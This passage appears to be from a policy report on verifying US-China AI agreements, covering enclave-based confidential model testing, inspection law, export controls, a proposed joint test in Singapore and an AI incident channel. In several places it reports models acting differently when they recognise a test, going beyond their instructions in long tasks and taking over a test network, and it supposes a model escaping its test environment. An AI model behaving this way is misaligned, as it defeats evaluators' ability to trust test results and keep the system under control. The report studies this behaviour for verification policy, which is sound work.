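The method has developed quickly. A 2024 pilot with the British institute and Anthropic used GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, and five rows of test data. *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran safety tests on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, at about twice the normal cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) concluded that the method needed to become significantly more efficient before it would work for frontier models.

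The January judgement is out of date for small closed models. By November, Google had let two outside groups test a commercial closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave on a single H100. One was AVERI, an American auditing institute, which used questions that no model had seen, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them. The other, Singapore's AI safety institute, used its own private questions about content that is harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues say that this kind of protection reduces speed by less than 5%, and that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

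Rivals could not yet rely on the same arrangement. Google owned the model, rented out the computer and ran the service that confirmed the enclave's fingerprint. The protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not work together against the user, which is harder to accept when the cloud company is also the developer under test. Some of Google's code was also too difficult to rewrite for inspection, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without seeing it. A Chinese tester would also have to trust Intel and Nvidia, which made the processors. A neutral site would solve part of this problem, but the tester would still depend on the chip makers.

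Frontier models are too large for one processor, so the enclave would have to span many connected machines, which Trask and colleagues describe as future work. The pilot's test was also simple. It used written questions, whereas the British tests of GPT-6 Astra gave the model tools and let it work for days. Good testers change their methods as they learn what a model can do, but every interim result discloses something to them. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system could eventually do this testing inside the enclave and have its memory wiped afterwards, if such systems become reliable enough.

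Even a perfect enclave doesn't guarantee that the developer has supplied the right model. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing the weights and code in the test with those the developer uses in training or in its service. That comparison needs a trustworthy record from the data centre, so confidential evaluation depends on the other layers unless the tester trusts the developer.

### Objections

The objection most likely to stop an agreement is that inspection would leak secrets. Operators in the RAND design have to declare their weights, data and code, which a rival would want to steal. Under the proposed protection, inspectors would control the machines that do the checking and the host would control the room around them, so that only an agreed answer gets out. Hosts could also take apart a random sample of the sensors to look for hidden transmitters. This seems to answer the objection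 well for re-running and confidential tests, where a yes or no is often enough. It is a much weaker answer for inspectors who stay at a site for months, and Scher and colleagues accept that their own agreement risks leaking sensitive information. Managed access would only partly reduce that risk.

Software is also easy to copy and hide, and counting chips would not reveal a forbidden model stored on a few drives. Inspectors might notice a hidden model if it had to run on many chips, as one replacing thousands of workers would. But a model that attacks computers could do harm on far fewer, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over the British institute's test network very cheaply. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale use may be dangerous and that most of their layers would miss it. An agreement can therefore limit the training of new models much better than the use of existing ones.

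A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as GPT-6 Astra may have done. Its score can then be misleading even if verification proves that the inspectors tested the right model with the right questions. Testing the model inside an enclave on records of real use would help, because ordinary requests contain fewer signs of a test. Inspectors could also examine how the developer trained the model. Neither method would reliably find behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, so an agreement should not treat a pass as proof that a model is safe.

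Capability can also rise without more compute, because developers keep finding better algorithms. Governments could keep lowering the compute limit, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites, which are the hardest to detect.

MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into better training methods and checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. A ban on this research is much harder to verify than a ban on large clusters, since a few people with a small computer can test many new ideas. Baker and colleagues expect that no agreement could keep AI below a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments learn what a new model can do and prepare defences before others can build one like it. This aim is more modest than MIRI's, but the available methods come much closer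 to achieving it.

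## Who could authorise an agreement, and what stands in the way

An American developer could let a Chinese institute test one of its models under a private contract, if neither government objected. A binding limit on training in both countries would probably need a vote in the US Congress. Several other kinds of agreement lie between these two and differ mainly in who must approve them and what they can require companies to do.

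### From a contract to a treaty

The simplest kind of agreement is a contract between a developer and a foreign institute. It can fix the dates of a test, the number of queries and who sees the results, and a court can enforce it. But it doesn't bind either government, so either state can still forbid the test.

A memorandum between two testing institutes carries more weight because it commits officials, though the commitment is usually political rather than legal. CAISI and a Chinese counterpart could use one to agree on methods and a schedule, but CAISI could not promise that an American company would supply a model. Congress would soon see the text, because since 2023 the State Department has had to send lawmakers new international agreements every month, including non-binding ones likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy.

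An executive agreement binds the country under international law. The president can make one alone if he promises only what he already has the power to do, such as answering a hotline. He cannot use one to override a statute, or to make a company admit foreign inspectors when no statute requires it to.

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all 100 attend. The Chemical Weapons Convention won 74 votes in 1997, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty won only 48 two years later. The president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary law, as Nixon did in 1972 with the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. That requires a simple majority in each house, although ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes.

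| Instrument | Who approves it in the United States | Who approves it in China | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company contract | The developer, and the Commerce Department if the test needs a licence | The institute and the ministry above it | Open one model to one tester |
| Memorandum between institutes | The Commerce Department, in consultation with the State Department | The ministry, or the State Council on important matters | Set methods and schedules |
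| Executive agreement | The president | Usually the State Council | Bind the governments, within existing law |
| Agreement approved by law | Both houses of Congress and the president | The State Council or the legislature, depending on content | Bind the governments and, if the law says so, companies |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present, then the president | The legislature's Standing Committee | Bind the governments; companies usually need a further law |

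Even a treaty that clears these hurdles may not last. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate. The first Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a recent law required.

### When Congress has to agree

The US president cannot, on their own authority, commit the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a treaty or the authority of an act of Congress for such a commitment.

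A joint test limits nothing, so the statute would not apply to it. A ceiling on training compute is harder to classify. A model that a company sells to hospitals and programmers hardly seems like an armament, but the statute might apply if the ceiling also covered the Pentagon's own systems or models that the military uses to attack networks. No court seems to have applied the statute to software, and members of Congress would probably argue over whether it applies long before a judge ruled on the question.

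The statute covers only obligations, so a president can avoid it by making a political promise. In 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing most American short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev soon announced similar cuts. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. A president who made a similar promise on AI could limit the government's own work but would have no obvious general power to stop a private company from training a model in the United States. An agreement that binds developers would therefore need Congress, whether or not a model counts as an armament.

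### Who decides in Beijing

Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, the Standing Committee of the legislature, the National People's Congress, ratifies treaties and important agreements. These include any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law, as an inspection agreement might well do. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many lesser agreements, and ministries can conclude some in their own names. In practice the Communist Party's leaders decide first, so the Standing Committee is unlikely to reject an agreement they support.

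The Chinese body that would carry out the work is harder to identify. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China has no central equivalent of CAISSI. The internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the state planning commission share authority over AI companies. Many of the most experienced testers work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a model. CAISSI would therefore have to choose between a partner with authority and one with expertise, or persuade Beijing to combine them.

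CAISI is not a strong partner either, even if its annual budget is the $15 million that Lee and Hedlin report rather than the $10 million reported elsewhere. They add that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government.

### Export licences and the order of 12 June

US rules on exports and deemed exports cover controlled technology and source code, which someone who only uses a program does not normally receive. On that reasoning, a foreign tester who sends prompts to a model and reads the answers should not need a licence, unless the answers themselves contain controlled technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

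A Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 undermined this reasoning. It restricted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted. ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), a Reuters story, says officials feared misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries. Anthropic believed the government knew of a way to bypass the safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws.

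The order also applied to foreign nationals inside American companies, including Anthropic's own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this in a later letter, when he wrote that these employees would no longer need a licence. Anthropic had switched off both models for all users, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. It is unclear whether the order was stricter than the ordinary rules on deemed exports, which treat permanent residents like citizens, because Reuters describes the people covered simply as non-citizens.

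On 26 June, Lutnick's letter partly lifted the restrictions. More than 100 American companies and institutions, along with their foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 again, but everyone else still needed a licence. By 1 July the White House had cleared both models after a cybersecurity review (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*). The episode lasted less than three weeks.

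The order means that a test by foreigners may fall under export control even if the weights stay with the developer. The department can impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter, without changing its general rules, and it appears to have done so here. No court seems to have ruled on whether answering a foreigner's prompts is an export. A developer planning a test with Chinese officials would want a licence, or a written statement that it needs none, before the test began.

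It could not easily predict the result. A lawyer at FIRE, an American free-speech group, complained to Reuters that nobody knew how the government had picked the approved companies.

### Secrets on both sides

Testers may lawfully see a developer's trade secrets if the developer consents, but only on the terms it sets. American officials are also bound by the Trade Secrets Act, under which a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority must lose the job and can go to prison for up to a year. So CAISI's staff could not tell Chinese counterparts what they had learned in earlier tests unless the company agreed.

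Chinese testers would be bound mainly by contract. If the contract sent disputes to arbitration in Singapore, a Chinese court would normally have to enforce the award under the New York Convention of 1958. Compensation would not make a leaked secret confidential again, however, so the developer would do better to show the testers only what the test requires. Testing on records of real conversations would also be a problem, because a 2025 US Justice Department rule restricts Chinese access to large sets of sensitive personal data about Americans.

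Chinese law could stop the testers from bringing their own questions. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, forbids sending state secrets abroad without approval, including those in science and technology. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if disclosed. An institute's unpublished questions about attacks on power stations could fall into either category. Beijing may soon add another restriction. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that two ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, while promising to allow normal international exchanges.

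Testing a Chinese company's unreleased model would raise a different issue under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law (2021), which forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The fine can reach five million yuan, or roughly $700,000. A testing institute that cannot punish anyone is probably not a law enforcement body. The European Commission's AI Office, whose work can lead to a large fine for a company, looks much more like one. CAISI falls between the two, since it has no enforcement powers but belongs to the department that enforces export controls against Chinese companies.

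### How foreign inspectors got into American factories

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* that a workplace safety inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A treaty cannot remove this right, so the Senate made warrants a condition of its consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress then wrote the warrant procedure into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

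The American government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They must show that the convention covers that kind of plant and that the inspectorate chose it under the convention's rules, but they don't need evidence of wrongdoing. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. An owner who still refuses after a judge issues a warrant breaks the law.

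The statute also limits the risks of letting inspectors in. An FBI agent accompanies every team, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so admitting foreign inspectors does not expose a company to its usual regulators. Samples may not leave the country for analysis. A company can claim compensation from the United States if an inspector leaks its secrets.

Section 307 lets the president refuse any inspection that he thinks may threaten national security. The convention gives members no such right, and arms control specialists objected that other countries could copy the exception. The dispute has remained mostly theoretical because nobody has requested a challenge inspection.

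Congress could copy the rules for routine inspections almost unchanged. An AI agreement would define which data centres each country must declare, an inspectorate would choose among them by a neutral method, and a judge could issue a warrant on that basis. Congress would replace the ban on taking samples abroad with one on taking model weights out of the building.

The rest would work less well. If China accused an American developer of running a secret training site, US officials would have to persuade a judge that there was probable cause, and their evidence might be Chinese intelligence that Beijing refused to explain. Section 307 would also matter far more than it does for chemical plants, because few solvent factories are important to national security but every frontier developer arguably is. A president could therefore refuse every visit and still comply with the statute. A narrower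 clause could let him close part of a site to inspectors if he offered another way to answer their question, which is roughly how managed access already works.

The government might have to pay developers for the intrusion if inspectors stayed for months, an issue that a 96-hour visit avoids. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farm owners' property by giving union organisers access for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court distinguished ordinary government inspections, but permanent foreign monitoring is much less like those than a chemical inspection is. Compensation would be affordable, but Congress should settle the matter in advance.

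Adopting a similar statute would also take time. Congress passed the original 18 months after the Senate approved the convention, and inspections of private American plants began only in 2000.

### A joint test in Singapore

Suppose CAISSI and a Chinese institute want to test a closed American model together in Singapore. The model is already on sale and keeps its normal safeguards. It runs on the developer's servers in the United States, and the testers access it from Singapore. They want to know whether the model goes beyond its instructions during long simulated tasks. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra did. This is a sensible first question because both governments worry about it, and the answer would teach neither government much about building a better model.

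If the two sides met in a third country, Chinese officials would not need American visas, and American testers would not have to work under China's Counter-Espionage Law. Keeping the servers in the United States would also avoid complications with chip export licences. A rule announced on 16 November requires licences to ship advanced American chips to Singapore and several other countries, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If the developer ran the model in Singapore, even on its own machines, it would also have to send the weights there.

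| Approval | Who grants it | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision to cooperate | The US president | Fear of helping a competitor |
| 2. Decision to cooperate | The Chinese leadership | Little wish to endorse an American test |
| 3. Memorandum between the institutes | The Commerce Department and a Chinese ministry | No obvious Chinese partner |
| 4. Access to the model | The developer | Distillation, and its own ban on Chinese users |
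| 5. Export licence, or a statement that none is needed | The Commerce Department, with other departments | No published criteria |
| 6. Travel and use of Chinese test questions | The Chinese institute's ministry and secrecy officials | Overclassification |
| 7. Permission to hold the test | Singapore | Small, if both powers ask |
| 8. Publication of the results | The developer and both governments | Anyone who looks bad may object |

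Several legal restrictions complicate the third approval. The general science agreement between the United States and China would be a poor legal basis, because its 2024 renewal covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies. Since 2011, annual spending laws have restricted the White House science office's bilateral work with China, which is a reason to leave the test to the Commerce Department. The Chinese partner must not be on the department's Entity List. That appears to exclude the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute that the United States added to the list in 2025.

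The licence could take too long to be useful. Under a 1995 executive order, the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy have up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so the testers might receive permission to examine a model only after its developer had replaced it. They could avoid this by applying for a licence that covers a series of models.

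The eight approvals are linked, so their chances can't simply be multiplied, which at 80% each would give the whole test a 17% chance. A president who wanted the test could make the Commerce Department hurry, and a decision by the Chinese leadership would settle most of what the ministries do. The test's chance therefore depends mostly on the first two rows, with the developer and the publication of results as separate risks.

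The American decision seems the most likely to fail, either because Washington refuses openly or because it never issues a licence. The September request over British testing concerned unreleased models, but Britain is a close ally. The Chinese decision should be easier because the model is American and Beijing would risk only its test questions. It would be harder if Washington asked for an unreleased Chinese model in return.

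Publication is probably the next weakest point. The institutes could reduce the risk by agreeing before the test that each may publish its own scores after a fixed period and that the developer may remove trade secrets but not conclusions.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

So far, the US and Chinese governments have agreed only to talk. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration, but no regular series of talks followed. They discussed it again in September 2026 during trade consultations, just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Xinhua called the consultations candid, in-depth and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

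On 25 September the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, as well as a channel for AI incidents. It said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term for AI, but the Chinese government's statement kept the ordinary word; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House promised another exchange by November, while the Chinese government promised one in November. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

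Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most relevant statement on model testing on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Such an exchange would involve discussing how to test models, without requiring either side to let the other test anything. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not mention the subject.

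Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The same day, Trump told the summit that America opposed any global regulation of AI. The next day he said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

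Bessent also said that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The American broadcaster VOA found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard in any case, since an inspector who watched an officer press a button could not tell how much the officer had thought about the decision.

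It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the two governments had announced no separate date for it, and they do not appear to have reported a separate session since. *US President Donald Trump and China President Xi Jinping set up crisis* (2026), a wire report carried by EdexLive, had interpreted the September promise as referring to the leaders' own meeting. If the governments count that meeting, they kept their promise, but it lasted an hour and also covered trade, which left little time for comparing test methods. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

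Each government could still learn something about the other's closed models through the incident channel. A warning that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment would reveal what the model can do, which satellites and published documents would not. But the governments have not said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what the recipient should do. The recipient would also have no way to check the message. Either government could also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon.

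### Starting small

Several specialists told VOA that the dialogue should begin modestly. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised entry into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

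Triolo's threshold would produce more messages and so more practice, while Chan's would be easier for two suspicious governments to accept. The governments could start with Chan's threshold and lower it later. Triolo also points out that each government must first require its own companies to report incidents, since it can't pass on ones it doesn't know about. This is probably the best argument for starting with domestic reform. Lee and Hedlin want Washington to make testing and reporting compulsory, and Beijing to combine its legal authority with its technical expertise. Each government could do this without the other's consent, and the reforms would help even if the dialogue collapsed.

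Small steps also show each side how the other behaves. The institutes could begin by comparing their scores for an open-weight model, which would need no access to anyone's secrets. The Singapore test would be a reasonable next step. If a Chinese model were later trained on answers from that test, Washington would have learned a good deal about how the Chinese side behaves, at little loss to itself.

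The weakness of this approach is that small steps may never lead to larger ones. The American and Chinese nuclear exchange of the 1990s never extended to warheads. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

### The case against any access

Opponents in Washington base their case on the American lead, which Bessent calls the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump put the point more simply after Shenzhen: "Whoever wins SI wins." On this view, even a careful test helps a rival, and the United States gains little because it can already download most of the leading Chinese models. Opponents can also cite the accusations of distillation and the difficulty of punishing a Chinese institute that broke its word.

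This is a strong argument against showing Chinese testers an unreleased model with its safeguards off. It is much weaker against the Singapore test, since the testers would see only what an ordinary customer in Singapore can buy. The United States would gain China's signed agreement to a shared method and a precedent for asking to test Chinese models that their developers do not publish. That precedent could soon be valuable because, according to Lee and Hedlin, Beijing has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

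The objection in Beijing is that Washington seems to want both countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage, as Cui Fan, a professor at a Beijing university, says (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). The timing of the latest chip restrictions, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, supports his reading. Chinese officials also have reason to expect that Washington would use a poor assessment result against their companies, because it has used CAISI's earlier studies in its publicity.

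A rule limiting how the results can be used would partly answer this objection. The institutes could agree that neither government will cite a joint test as grounds for export controls or sanctions. Washington might refuse, because it would not want to ignore a danger that a test uncovered. It could reasonably promise not to penalise a company merely for taking part. But Beijing would have to trust that promise, and the chip restrictions would stay in place.
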